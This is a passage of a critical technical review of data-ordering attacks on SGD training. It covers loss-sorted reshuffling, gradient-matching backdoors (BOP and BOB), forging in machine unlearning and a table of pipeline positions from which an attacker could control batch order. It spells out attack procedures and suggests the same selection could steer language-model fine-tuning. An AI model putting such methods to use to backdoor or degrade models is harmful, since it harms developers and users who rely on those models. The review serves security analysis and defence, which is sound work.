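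Two patterns in the CIFAR-10 results give another reason for doubt, and lost augmentation would account for both. With batches of 32, the low-to-high and high-to-low policies left the model within 0.6 points of each other, although they are exact opposites. The damage also didn't shrink with larger batches, although the theory predicts that it should. It averaged 11.6 points over the four policies with batches of 32 and 12.7 points with batches of 128. Lost augmentation would also explain why the news classifier was unharmed, since it had no random crops or rotations to lose, but that classifier differed from the others in architecture and optimiser too.

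The paper's extended results don't include a control that replays the frozen batches in random order. If accuracy still fell to about 79% on CIFAR-10 under that control, the sorting would have contributed nothing to the drop. A second control, which kept the groups but augmented the images afresh, would be needed to separate the effect of the frozen groups from that of the frozen pixels. A single shuffle had only a mild effect on Wu, Yun and Sra's ResNet-18, so the groups may account for only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

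Some programmers already keep the groups fixed and shuffle only their order, perhaps by accident. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), a study of privacy-preserving training, searched public code on GitHub and found about 290 files that divide a dataset into batches before shuffling it, compared with about 10,800 that shuffle first. The study measured the effect on privacy guarantees, not on accuracy.

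An attacker with access between the augmentation step and the model could still use frozen batches in practice. But freezing batches switches off augmentation, which goes beyond controlling order, and the attacker might not need to sort anything. An attacker who controls only which files the software reads can't freeze the pixels, because cropping and rotation happen later. The right-hand column of the table applies to that attacker, and it gives little reason to fear reordering.

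### Reshuffling still does damage

Reshuffling also remained effective with fresh data. It lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by at least 55 points in every run, and the news classifier's by about 28 to 54 points under three of the four policies. Frozen batches did exaggerate the damage in some of the CIFAR-100 results. With batches of 32, the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 44 to 58 points with frozen batches and 13 to 19 points with fresh data.

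Under high-to-low reshuffling with fresh data, the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy fell as batch size grew, from 62% with batches of 32 to 43% with 64 and 13% with 128. The earlier argument that sorting keeps batches unrepresentative at any size could explain why larger batches didn't protect the model, but on its own it doesn't explain why they increased the damage. Batch normalisation may contribute to the increase.

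The inward policy is the exception on AGNews. It lowered accuracy by at most 8 points in any of its six runs, while the outward policy lowered it by 17 to 35 points. This is possibly because the inward policy ends each epoch on examples of middling loss, while the outward policy ends on the easiest and hardest ones. The last batches have the most recent influence on the model when its accuracy is measured. The difference between the policies also suggests that the experiments followed the pseudocode rather than the diagram's caption, because taking examples one at a time would have given both policies balanced batches.

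The size of the reshuffling effect is uncertain, because Shumailov and colleagues' description of which epochs they reported is hard to believe. According to their table caption, all the reshuffled models performed best in the first epoch, while the attacker was still recording data. This is plausible for CIFAR-10, where the reported training accuracies are around 20% and the test accuracies are slightly higher. If so, the 26% to 31% in the table describes the model before the attack and understates the damage.

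For CIFAR-100, the reported training accuracy under outward reshuffling with frozen batches of 32 is 99.8%, and the test accuracy is 18%. A ResNet-50 would not get nearly every training image right during its first pass through a hundred-class dataset, so these figures probably come from a later epoch, after the model had memorised the sorted batches. If so, the attacked model did at some point reach 18% on new images, which is a terrible result but well above the 1% expected from guessing.

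The caption also states that the authors selected the best epoch by test loss, which conflicts with the reordering results. A model that gives all 100 classes equal probability has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. The reported test losses for the reordered CIFAR-100 models with batches of 32 are 4.4 to 5.5, so an almost untrained network would have had a lower loss than most of them. The caption later refers to reporting the best test accuracy, which is more likely to be the selection rule.

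### Attacking a single epoch

To test whether reordering could slow training, Shumailov and colleagues attacked only the tenth epoch of a ResNet-18's 100-epoch training run and left the data in random order for the rest. Reordering from low to high loss in that epoch left the model's accuracy about 3 percentage points lower at epoch 100. Batches containing a single class did the most damage, and the researchers describe the attack as resetting training progress.

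This experiment largely avoids the frozen-batch problem, because one repeated epoch gives the model little chance to memorise anything. The 3-point gap is less certain, because it lies at the top of the range the researchers give for ordinary variation in test accuracy, and their error bars show variation between batches rather than between training runs. After 90 epochs of normal training, most of the effect of one bad epoch should have faded. A lasting gap would mean that the attack had pushed the network into a region that ordinary training couldn't easily leave. Establishing that would require several repeated runs.

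The single-class result is easier to explain. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, so if an attacker orders the data one class at a time in batches of 32, the model makes about 156 consecutive updates on images with the same label. It can lower its loss on these images by predicting that label for every input, and the batches contain no examples of other classes to counteract this.

An attacker can build these batches from the labels alone, without a surrogate model or any losses. Sorting by loss may work partly because it produces similar batches. Early in training, a network tends to favour some classes over others, so examples from the favoured classes have low losses and end up in the same batches. No experiment in the paper separates this effect from the effect of loss itself, for instance by sorting within each class and then mixing the classes evenly.

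Shumailov and colleagues also measure slowing only indirectly. They report how far the model's accuracy still fell short at a fixed epoch, rather than how many extra epochs a victim willing to keep training would need to reach a chosen accuracy.

### The learning rate and other settings

The CIFAR-10 victim model was trained using Adam with a learning rate of 0.1, which is common for training a ResNet by SGD but is a hundred times Adam's usual default.

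Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by a running measure of their size. The paper gives the constants for these averages as 0.99 and 0.9, instead of the usual 0.9 and 0.999. If the paper lists them in the standard order, the average gradient reflects roughly the last 100 steps, but the measure of size reflects only the last 10. With these settings, when gradients suddenly shrink, the divisor falls long before the average gradient does. A tenfold drop with no change of sign would make the steps grow to more than five times their normal length before they settled. An attacker who orders examples from low to high loss can produce such a drop at the end of every epoch, when training goes from the hardest examples back to the easiest.

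This victim model seems to have been unstable even without an attack. Two of the CIFAR-10 runs with fresh data and batches of 32 have best test accuracies of 10.6% and 10.7%, barely above guessing. If the caption is right that those figures come from the clean first epoch, the models had learned almost nothing before the attack began.

Shumailov and colleagues report searching settings that included learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They conclude that the attack works well as long as the surrogate learns, doesn't converge straight away, and has a sufficient learning rate. But the curves they plot for victims trained with Adam all use 0.1, so the results don't show how a CIFAR-10 model with ordinary Adam settings would fare. The unusual Adam settings can't explain all the harm, because reshuffling also harmed the CIFAR-100 and AGNews victims, which were trained with SGD.

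### Trying to switch off ReLU units with 100 images

Li and colleagues sort by a different measure. Their attack tries to make the weights in one chosen layer as low as possible, in the hope that its ReLU units will get stuck at zero. The white-box attacker builds a short opening sequence, one image at a time:

1. Start from the victim's initial parameters and a pool of 5,000 images drawn from the 60,000 in MNIST.
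2. For each unused image in the pool, restore the initial parameters, train on the sequence chosen so far followed by that image, and add up all the weights in the target layer.
3. Append the image that gives the lowest total, and repeat until the sequence is long enough.

The attacker then places this sequence ahead of the remaining training images. The method is greedy, meaning it picks the best next image without considering whether a different choice would allow a better sequence later. As written, the algorithm needs about 25 million updates to choose 100 images, because it replays the whole sequence for every candidate. Saving the model after each choice would reduce that to about 495,000.

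Li and colleagues tested sequences of four lengths on a fully connected network, trained for five epochs with Adadelta, an optimiser that adapts its own step sizes. They measured these test accuracies (in per cent):

| Images placed first | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96 | 95.45 | 95.93 |
| 20 | 93.02 | 94.77 | 95.39 |
| 50 | 92.73 | 94.20 | 95.67 |
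| 75 | 91.95 | 93.77 | 95.27 |
| 100 | 92.06 | 93.82 | 95.04 |

The largest final drop in accuracy, 0.89 percentage points, amounts to 89 of the 10,000 test images. Placing 50 images first lowered final accuracy less than placing 20, so longer sequences didn't always do more harm. The accuracy gap was widest after the second epoch and then mostly narrowed, which looks more like a delay than lasting damage. Li and colleagues call the effect modest.

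Each row is a single run with the same random seed, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy would vary by chance. It also lacks a run that puts 100 randomly chosen images first, which would show whether the selection rule matters. The evaluation measures accuracy, not the number of inactive units, so it doesn't show whether the attack switched off any ReLU units. A layer's total weight can fall while most of its units remain active.

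### Little independent evidence

No other group appears to have published a replication of the 2021 image and text experiments. Li and colleagues used a different attack, and the small effect they found on an easy dataset neither confirms nor contradicts the large effect of reshuffling.

*Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) provides some theoretical support. It analyses two standard algorithms for minimax problems when an attacker reshuffles the data. In these problems, some parameters are adjusted to lower an objective while others are adjusted to raise it. If the number of epochs K is at least 10κ² log K, where κ measures how ill-conditioned the problem is, the main term in the error bound shrinks as 1/K², ignoring logarithmic factors.

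The paper presents this analysis as an explanation of why reshuffling both lowers accuracy and lengthens training, but it fits the longer training better. Because the bound shrinks towards zero, the attacked algorithm still reaches the solution eventually, so the bound can't explain a classifier stuck near random guessing. The neural networks in the 2021 experiments also probably fall outside the analysis's assumptions, as with the any-order guarantees for SGD.

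LeDoux reports a much larger effect of order on networks learning arithmetic modulo 9,973. The training set contained 0.3% of the possible inputs. With a new shuffle each epoch, the network reached 0.30% test accuracy after 5,000 epochs. With two fixed orders, one of them a random order reused every epoch, it reached 99.5% within 487 and 659 epochs. A third, adversarial order prevented learning entirely.

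The adversarial result is weak evidence about degradation, because the shuffled baseline hardly learned anything either, so the attacker had almost no accuracy to reduce. The success of the frozen random order is more relevant to the 2021 experiments. It shows that repeating one order can greatly change the outcome, here for the better, without any sorting by loss. This strengthens the case for including a frozen random order as a control.

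## Implanting chosen behaviour with clean examples

Sorting by loss can only make a model worse or slower to train. To implant a particular behaviour, the attacker has to steer each update. Shumailov and colleagues do this with gradient matching, which is a form of replacement rather than pure ordering.

### Gradient matching

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images, labels them all as the target class and puts them in the training set. The gradients of those images teach the network to associate the trigger with the class. But SGD uses only the average gradient of a batch, so any other batch with the same average would produce the same update. A gradient-matching attacker therefore makes the triggered images in private and never serves them. For each update it wants to control, the attacker

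1. adds the trigger to some training images, labels them as the target class and computes the gradient of this poisoned batch;
2. draws 300 random batches of genuine, correctly labelled images and computes the gradient of each;
3. measures the distance between each genuine gradient and the poisoned one;
4. serves the genuine batch that came closest.

The attacker then starts again, because the update has changed all the gradients. A black-box attacker computes the gradients on a surrogate model instead of the victim's.

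The six cat and dog photographs used earlier have gradients of 5, 4 and 3 for the cats and −1, −2 and −3 for the dogs. Suppose the poisoned batch has a gradient of 3.4 and the attacker draws three candidate pairs: c1 with d1 (average gradient 2), c3 with d3 (0) and c1 with c3 (4). The attacker serves c1 and c3, the closest pair, which misses the target by 0.6. With more draws it might have found c2 and c3, which miss by 0.1. No pair could reach a poisoned gradient of 6, because no photograph has a gradient above 5 and an average can't exceed its largest member.

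With one parameter, a near match is easy to find. A real network has millions, and one batch has to match the poisoned gradient in all of them at once. Shumailov and colleagues call an exact search intractable and settle for random draws, on the grounds that the network still learns the poison over several imperfect batches. They also found that the attack works best when the attacker leaves part of each batch, up to 30%, to ordinary random examples. (The paper uses the same symbol for the remaining, chosen examples as for poisoned data. Its insistence that the attack serves only clean data implies that they are genuine.)

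In an appendix, Shumailov and colleagues plot the error of the best match against the number of draws, for batches of 32. They settle on 300 draws because most of the improvement comes in the first hundred, but the match is still rough at that point. The plotted error starts near 1, and the axis goes down only to about 0.75 even though the search continues to 700 draws. They don't explain how they normalise the error. If they divide by the error of a typical first draw, the best of 700 batches was only about a quarter closer to the poisoned gradient than a random batch.

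### Changing the label of one image

Batch-order poisoning (BOP) aims at a single input. Shumailov and colleagues trained four image classifiers on clean data for 10 epochs, then served each one 95 matched batches and tracked how it scored one randomly chosen image. The attacker's class overtook the others after about 3 to 5 batches on ResNet-18 and VGG-11, about 10 on MobileNet and about 50 on VGG-16. (The VGG networks are older image classifiers with 11 and 16 layers.)

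These results came quickly, but they cover only one image per network, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it succeeds. The networks also lost up to 10% of their accuracy. At the upper end, relabelling one image could cause about a thousand new errors on a test set of 10,000. Knowing how many of those errors also went to the attacker's class would help distinguish a targeted change from a general push towards that class.

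### Backdoors in an image classifier

Batch-order backdooring (BOB) targets every input that carries the trigger. Shumailov and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the black-box surrogate. They tried two triggers, a flag-like pattern spread across the whole image and a block of nine white lines that erases the top part. Each affects about 30% of the image.

The table gives trigger accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across target classes.

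| Training data | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random genuine data | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Edited images and labels | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
| BOB, flag, white-box | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| BOB, flag, black-box | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| BOB, white lines, white-box | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
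| BOB, white lines, black-box | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

With ten classes, chance is 10%. The flag results are far above that for both kinds of attacker. The attack reduced ordinary accuracy little or not at all, as the attacked networks scored 78% to 83% on clean test images, compared with 80% to 82% after normal training. The white lines worked much less well, and a black-box attacker using them beat chance by only 6 or 7 percentage points.

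The paper's introduction gives figures of 91% for the white-box attacker and 68% for the black-box attacker. Both use the stronger trigger and each attacker's best batch size, 32 for white-box and 128 for black-box. At a batch size of 32, the black-box figure is 56%.

An attacker who wants a particular target class can't rely on these averages. The flag results vary between classes by 13 to 23 points, so the same attack may nearly always work for one class and usually fail for another. This spread also makes it hard to draw conclusions from the black-box attacker's better result with batches of 128. The white-box results for both triggers fall steadily as batches grow.

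The paper gives three accounts of how many matched batches the victim received. According to the main text, the attacker injected up to 20 for every 50,000 ordinary examples over 10 epochs, then another 80. The table's caption describes 10 epochs of normal training followed by 10 matched batches, and the captions in the appendix give 90. The first account comes to at most 280 batches, or just under 2% of all the examples served if each batch holds 32 images. The difference may not matter much for trigger accuracy, since Shumailov and colleagues report that most models needed only 3 to 5 matched batches.

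In all three accounts, the attack batches come last and the backdoor is measured immediately afterwards. Nobody then trained the backdoored network on random data to see whether the behaviour would last. It needs to last only if the attacker loses control of the sampler before training ends.

### Backdoors in a text classifier

For the AGNews test, the trigger was a string of 50 commas and the victim was a small word-embedding classifier, trained for a single epoch before the attack. An appendix gives these trigger accuracies (in per cent):

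| Training data | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random genuine data | 16.3 ± 11.2 | 11.0 ± 4.6 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
| BOB, white-box | 68.8 ± 23.5 | 36.4 ± 15.7 | 5.1 ± 1.5 |
| BOB, black-box | 58.0 ± 19.9 | 32.0 ± 16.4 | 3.2 ± 2.3 |

The attack clearly raised trigger accuracy with batches of 32 but barely worked with batches of 128. With the smaller batches, it also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 5 points.

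The baseline row reports average trigger accuracies of 16%, 11% and 0.2%, which are strangely low. A model must put each triggered article into one of four categories, so its trigger accuracies for the four possible targets add up to 100% and average 25%. Either Shumailov and colleagues tested only some of the target classes, or they measured something other than what the caption describes. BOB still beats the baseline in the same column, but comparing any of these figures with "chance" is risky.

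The trigger is also unusually crude. Its fifty commas can outnumber the words in a short news item, and because the classifier averages over the whole input, they may outweigh the article. Genuine articles also contain commas, so training on genuine batches can directly change how the network treats commas. CIFAR-10 photographs don't give the attacker the same help with a flag pattern.

### Why the sample bound doesn't explain the results

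Shumailov and colleagues support gradient matching with a formula for how many random batches the attacker has to draw. For a model with one parameter, they treat the gradients of random batches as normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance q that one batch lands within a small distance ε of the target gradient g† is then

q ≈ (2ε/σ) · φ((g† − μ)/σ)

where φ is the standard bell curve. The chance that n draws all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ, so an attacker who wants to succeed with probability 1 − p needs

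n = ln p / ln(1 − q)

An attacker who wants a 95% chance of landing within a tenth of a standard deviation of the target needs 36 draws if the target lies at the mean, and about 3,400 if it lies three standard deviations away.

Larger batches should therefore make the attack harder. Going from 32 to 128 examples per batch halves σ, so a target that was 1.5 standard deviations from the mean is now 3 away. With the same absolute tolerance, the required number of draws rises from about 114 to about 1,700. The attacker in the experiments always drew 300. The white-box results on both datasets decline as batch size increases, which matches the formula.

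For models with many parameters, the argument needs the covariance matrix of the gradients to be non-singular, which means that the gradients must vary in every possible direction. Shumailov and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise. If every genuine gradient has the form (x, 2x), the attacker can never reach (1, 1), and the best it can do is (0.6, 1.2), at a distance of about 0.45. (They give 0.5, which is correct if distance means the sum of the two errors.)

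Yet the condition fails whenever a model has at least as many parameters as training examples. The gradients of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can differ from their mean in at most 49,999 independent directions, and even the compact VGG-16 commonly used on that dataset has about 15 million parameters. The attacker therefore can't count on matching a given poisoned gradient exactly, even by searching every possible batch, and can match only the part that lies in directions the genuine gradients cover.

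The formula for many parameters has another flaw. It calculates how many draws the attacker needs to match each coordinate of the gradient separately, then takes the largest of these numbers. This guarantees a match for every coordinate, but the matches may come from different batches, and the attacker needs a single batch that matches them all.

Suppose a model has ten parameters whose gradients vary independently, the target lies at the mean, and the attacker again wants each coordinate within a tenth of a standard deviation with 95% confidence. The published formula gives about 64 draws, but the attacker needs about 290 billion for a single batch to match all ten coordinates.

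So the bound doesn't support the paper's claim that an attacker can "introduce arbitrary behaviors into any models" trained by SGD. Shumailov and colleagues also suggest that larger datasets make the attack more effective. A larger dataset contains more possible batches, but this helps little when the attacker draws only 300 of them at random. BOB achieved its results without a close match, so they need another explanation.

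### What forging shows about imitation

Research on machine unlearning offers more evidence on how well genuine batches can imitate a gradient. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a model, for instance because someone has withdrawn consent to the use of their data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes how a model's owner could fake this. The owner leaves the model unchanged but rewrites the training log, replacing each batch that contained the unwanted example with a batch without it that would have produced almost the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and say they based it on the data-ordering attack. Shumailov is one of the paper's four authors, so the evidence isn't fully independent.

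The six photographs allow a perfect forgery. Suppose the owner trained on c2 and d1, whose gradients average 1.5, and now has to forget c2. The owner can claim to have used c1 and d2, whose gradients also average 1.5.

Thudi and colleagues tested forging on LeNet-5 and MNIST. They took a training step that used a particular image, drew random batches from the rest of the data and kept the batch whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the forged and real parameters were about 10⁻⁶ apart over 100 trials. When they could draw on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the distance was still below 10⁻⁴. Swapping individual images in the best batch helped only slightly, and the gains levelled off after fewer than ten swaps.

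These distances are small partly because they compare parameters after one step at a learning rate of 0.01. The distances between gradients are a hundred times larger. The distances are also absolute, not relative to the size of the gradients. On an easy dataset like MNIST, a partly trained network classifies most images correctly and has small gradients, so even two random batches may have similar gradients.

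Forging is also much easier than BOB, because the target gradient comes from a genuine batch. Thudi and colleagues' proof depends on this. If a single example's update has a total variance of σ² around the mean, then the average update of a batch of b examples is more than ε from the mean with probability at most σ²/(bε²). Two batches whose updates are both within ε of the mean differ by at most 2ε. Nearly all large batches have updates close to the mean, so they can replace one another. The measured error fell by several orders of magnitude as batches grew.

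Unlike a forger, a backdoor attacker needs a gradient that differs from the usual one, because otherwise the network would learn nothing new. The attacker's target gradient comes from triggered examples with false labels. Gradients from larger batches cluster more tightly around the mean, which leaves such a target further outside their range. This fits the results, in which larger batches made forging much more accurate but cut the white-box attacker's trigger accuracy on AGNews from 69% to 5%. Forging shows that the gradients of genuine batches can closely match each other, but it gives little reason to think they can match those of poisoned batches.

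Later papers on forging mostly study a wider choice of data than a data-ordering attacker has. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) proves that for a fully connected network, infinitely many altered versions of a batch can have exactly the same gradient as the original, provided that

d·b > d₁·(d + b)

where d is the number of input values, b the batch size and d₁ the width of the first hidden layer. For MNIST-sized images, with 784 pixels, and a first layer of 100 units, the condition holds for batches of 115 or more. But the proof changes the pixels, which a data-ordering attacker can't do, and it doesn't guarantee that the altered inputs are still valid images. The paper names this as the main barrier to exact forging.

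*The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the volume of inputs that could replace a given example, or a whole batch, while keeping the gradient within a tolerance. Turning that volume into a probability requires extra assumptions about where the data come from. The volume is also of little use to an attacker restricted to a fixed dataset unless one of the dataset's examples falls inside it.

The forger in *zkUnlearner* (2025) is closer to a data-ordering attacker, because it must pick its replacement batch, which can be any size, from the remaining genuine data. The paper names two known methods, random sampling and replacing each example with its closest neighbour in the same class. A backdoor is harder to imitate with the neighbour method. A photograph of a cat often closely resembles another cat photograph in the data, but a triggered cat labelled "truck" is unlikely to have a close neighbour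 among genuine trucks.

### Did the network learn the trigger?

If the matched batches only roughly imitate the poisoned ones, BOB may have taught the network to guess the target class by default for unfamiliar images, which is simpler than learning to link the flag to that class. The flag would then work because it makes an image unfamiliar. Shumailov and colleagues hint at this when they write that the method lets the attacker control a model's decision "when it makes a mistake", meaning when the input is far from the training data.

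This plausibly works through the biases in the network's last layer. A standard classifier has one bias per class, an adjustable number that raises or lowers the class's score on every input. Its gradient over a batch is the average probability that the network gives the class, minus the share of examples that belong to it. A poisoned batch in which every label is the target class pushes the target's bias up strongly. Genuine batches with many target-class images, especially images the network isn't yet sure about, push it in the same direction, so the matching step would tend to favour them. A random batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images has about three from any given class, but among 300 such batches, the one with the most has about nine.

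Training on such batches repeatedly would raise the target class's score for every image. A clear photograph of a frog would still look enough like a frog for the model to classify it correctly, but the model might assign a photograph covered in a flag pattern to the target class. The white lines leave most of the picture unchanged, which would explain why they worked much less well than the flag.

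The error rates also give the rival reading some support. With batches of 64, the black-box attacker's flag sent 49% of test images to the target class, but the network misclassified 78% of flagged images in total. At least 29% of flagged images therefore went to a wrong class other than the target. This means the network misclassified more than half of the flagged images that it didn't assign to the target class, compared with 17% of clean images. A network that had learned only to link the flag to one class wouldn't misclassify so many of the others.

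The case against the rival reading depends on which trigger the baseline covers. Ordinary training produced error rates of 27% to 31% on triggered images, but the table gives only one baseline for two very different triggers. If these figures apply to the flag, an unattacked network copes fairly well with flagged images, and the attack must have taught it to react to the flag. If they apply only to the white lines, the flag might badly disrupt an unattacked network's predictions too.

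Trigger accuracy alone can't settle this. For any one model, the trigger accuracies for the ten target classes average exactly 10%, even if the model puts every flagged image in the same class. The baseline's small spread of 1 to 2 points rules out a model that always picks one class, but again only for whichever trigger produced it.

To decide between the two readings, the experimenters could match gradients with the flag, then test the network on images with a different pattern of the same strength, such as random noise or a rearranged flag. If the network also assigned those images to the target class, the attack would have changed its default guess. If only the original flag had that effect, the network would have learned the trigger. A second experiment could skip gradients and train on whichever of the 300 batches contained the most target-class images. If that worked equally well,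 the attacker could simply count labels, since gradient matching would take more computation to achieve the same result.

If BOP's four target images were ordinary photographs that the network had previously classified correctly, then the attack overrode familiar evidence, which is harder to explain as a change of default. But accuracy also fell, so the attack may have pushed the network broadly towards one class, especially on VGG-16, where it took about 50 batches to succeed.

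Even a changed default could help an attacker who wants to evade a classifier by damaging an input. But it gives the attacker much less control than choosing an arbitrary trigger and an arbitrary response would, and someone who tested the model on damaged images might notice that it kept assigning them to the same class.

### Steering how a model treats different groups

Making a model treat one group worse than another takes less precision than implanting a backdoor, and data order alone may be enough. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reports that data order immediately affects fairness gaps, the differences in a model's performance across groups of people. A custom order for a single epoch improved fairness enough to compete with existing methods for reducing bias. An adversary could use similar orders to "freely control" the gaps within one epoch,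 even when the victim already uses a method to reduce them.

The paper also proposes estimating how much fairness varies between training runs from a single run, by measuring how much it varies between epochs. This works only if the order within an epoch largely determines the model's fairness at the end of it, regardless of earlier epochs. If so, an attacker should try to control the last epoch, and a victim who trains for another epoch in random order would probably undo most of the damage.

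The credit-scoring example on Light Blue Touchpaper relies on the opposite timing, putting ten rich men and ten poor women first. Pluralistic, a blog that repeated the example, stated as a general fact that whatever a model sees first has a profound effect on it. The evidence for this is thin. Twenty applicants wouldn't fill one batch of 32, so unless the company trained on them repeatedly, the attack would be a single update followed by thousands of ordinary ones. Li and colleagues' attack on the start of training had only a small effect.

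A company with these aims would probably do better to put its examples of rich men and poor women at the end of training, and to use many more than twenty. Shumailov and colleagues left fairness to future work.

### Selecting clean data for language models

An attacker could also use gradient matching before training begins, to choose which examples go into a dataset. They would compute the gradient of some unwanted behaviour, then pick genuine documents whose gradients point the same way. Because this attack works through selection rather than ordering, the victim would still train on a skewed sample even after shuffling the documents perfectly.

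Fine-tuning a language model would be a natural target, since developers often choose a small dataset from a much larger pool. Parameters also tend to change less than in training from scratch, so gradients computed at the start should stay relevant for longer. But the attacker would have to choose everything in advance, whereas the BOB attacker recomputes its target before each matched batch and can correct earlier misses. The AGNews experiment can't show whether this would work, because its classifier was tiny and trained from scratch, and the attacker chose each batch during training.

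## Who could control the order of training data

An attacker needs access to some point between the stored dataset and the training loop. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues name five places where the attack code could sit: the operating system, the disk, the software that samples the data, the distributed storage manager and the code that prefetches batches. They call the attack realistic and note that, for large models, different parties may control these components. But the paper doesn't test the attack from any of these places. Its published algorithm runs inside the program that trains the victim model and has access to the examples, the labels and the model itself.

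### The path of a batch

In a typical image-training program, the sampler draws a list of index numbers, such as 812, 40 and 3,977, without opening the images. Loading code finds the file for each index and requests it from the operating system, which fetches it from a local disk or network storage. The loading code then decodes each image, crops or rotates it at random, attaches the label and assembles the batch. It usually prepares a few batches ahead (prefetching) so that the accelerator, the processor that does the training arithmetic, doesn't have to wait.

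Larger companies may decide the order long before that. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, feeds data to models that train on thousands of accelerators. For models that learn from video, images and sound as well as text, ByteDance's software shuffles the whole dataset in advance and writes the result into lists of sample identifiers for each training step. About 10,000 other files map each identifier to a position inside a 20-gigabyte data file. ByteDance can therefore reorder the whole dataset by rearranging the lists, without changing the data files. The storage machines read the same lists and use their spare processing power to decode and crop samples before the training machines need them.

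*Threat Modeling for AI*, a security analysis from Intel (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), also lists sampling as a separate operation within training. It warns that defenders of an AI system increasingly have little or no visibility into large parts of the infrastructure that trains it.

The table shows what an attacker could probably do from each position, inferred from how these systems usually work. It assumes that the attacker controls only the named component. But a sampler often runs in the same process as the model, so malicious code in it may be able to read and change much more.

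| Position | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change | Attacks this permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Stored bytes, and which ones the computer requests | The bytes it returns | Swaps between records of equal length; sorting by loss is impractical |
| Operating system | Files and, with full privileges, the program's memory | Files and, with full privileges, the program's memory | All, if it can also run a surrogate |
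| Distributed storage manager | Files and requests; at ByteDance also order lists, decoded samples and checkpoints | Which record answers a request | All, given enough computing power |
| Sampler or order list | Index numbers | Order, grouping and frequency | Class-by-class batches if the numbering follows the classes; others need outside knowledge of the data |
| Loading and prefetching code | Decoded examples and labels | Order, grouping, frequency and the examples themselves | All, including frozen batches |
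| Outsourced training service | Examples, labels, losses and parameters | Everything | All, as a white-box attacker |
| Contributor to training code | Source code, and often the dataset | Seed, shuffle setting or sampler | A chosen seed, no shuffling, or a hidden version of any attack |

An attacker who controls only index numbers can still do harm. Many image datasets have one folder per class, and loading code often numbers the images folder by folder. If the attacker turns off shuffling for such a dataset, the model will train on one class at a time, which was the most damaging arrangement in Shumailov and colleagues' single-epoch experiment. The attacker only has to change one setting and doesn't need to know anything about the images or losses.

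Reordering data is harder from the storage system than from the sampler. A sampler can request a different image, but a disk can only return the wrong contents for the image requested, such as image 40 when the request was for image 812. This will probably fail if the two records have different lengths. If the labels are in a separate file, image 40 will also be paired with image 812's label, so the attack no longer uses only correctly labelled examples. Text already cut into sequences of equal length would be easier to swap.

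### Keeping pace with the victim

The black-box attacker that Shumailov and colleagues describe can start with no knowledge of the model or the data. Once training begins, it must read every example and its label, because it needs both to compute a loss. It must also keep the examples, or be able to fetch them again, and train a surrogate model as fast as the victim trains.

The extra computation can be small for attacks that sort by loss. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it once, so ranking the dataset before each epoch adds about a third to the computation needed to train the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate (LeNet-5) has about 60,000 parameters and the victim (ResNet-18) has about 11 million. The CIFAR-100 surrogate was larger relative to its victim, as MobileNet has about 3 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 24 million.

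Gradient matching takes far more computation. The attacker computes the gradients of 300 candidate batches for every one it serves. At the paper's highest count of 280 matched batches, that is 84,000 candidates, as many batches as the victim would process in 54 epochs of CIFAR-10. At the lowest count of 10 matched batches, the search is equivalent to about two epochs. The black-box attacker ran the search on a ResNet-18, similar in size to the VGG-16 it was attacking. With hardware like the victim's, the search would stall training for about as long as 300 training steps before each matched batch. The attacker could shorten the delay by spreading the search over many accelerators or using a smaller surrogate, although a smaller surrogate might produce worse matches.

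A disk controller could hardly carry out the attack. Its small processor handles blocks of bytes, so it would have to piece together the files, decode the images and find the labels before it could train a surrogate. It might not even receive requests for data after the first epoch, because operating systems keep recently used files in memory and CIFAR-10 takes up less than 200 megabytes.

A cloud service that prepares batches for its customers would be much better placed to control the order, because it already decodes the examples on its own servers. Chen and colleagues mention two existing systems, tf.data service and Ray Data, that can move this work to separate machines. ByteDance rejected that design, partly because decoded video would overload its network.

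ByteDance's own storage machines would also suit an attacker. Their processors are often only 20% to 30% busy, and training steps in the five runs that Chen and colleagues studied took 8 to 19 seconds on average, which might leave time to run a small surrogate model. The attacker might not need a surrogate, because the training machines save a checkpoint, including the model's parameters, to the same storage every 200 or 500 steps. Two of the five runs also saved the model's raw predictions at every step. Anyone who could read the checkpoints and had hardware big enough to run the model could score upcoming samples with the victim's own recent parameters. An attacker in the storage system may therefore be close to a white-box attacker rather than a black-box one.

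### Why not edit the data instead?

A blog post about the 2021 paper, *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*, raises the objection that someone who can change the order of the data "should be able to change the data too". Editing the data also implants backdoors more reliably than reordering it, as Shumailov and colleagues' own image experiments showed.

One reader of the post replied that many attackers can affect only the order of the data, and that anyone with the original dataset can find edits by comparing it with the edited copy. Access controls can limit an attacker to changing the order. As Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out, training normally needs only read access to the dataset, so its owner can stop the training process from changing it. The owner can also publish a signed hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the dataset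 does, but not if a program later reads the data in a different order.

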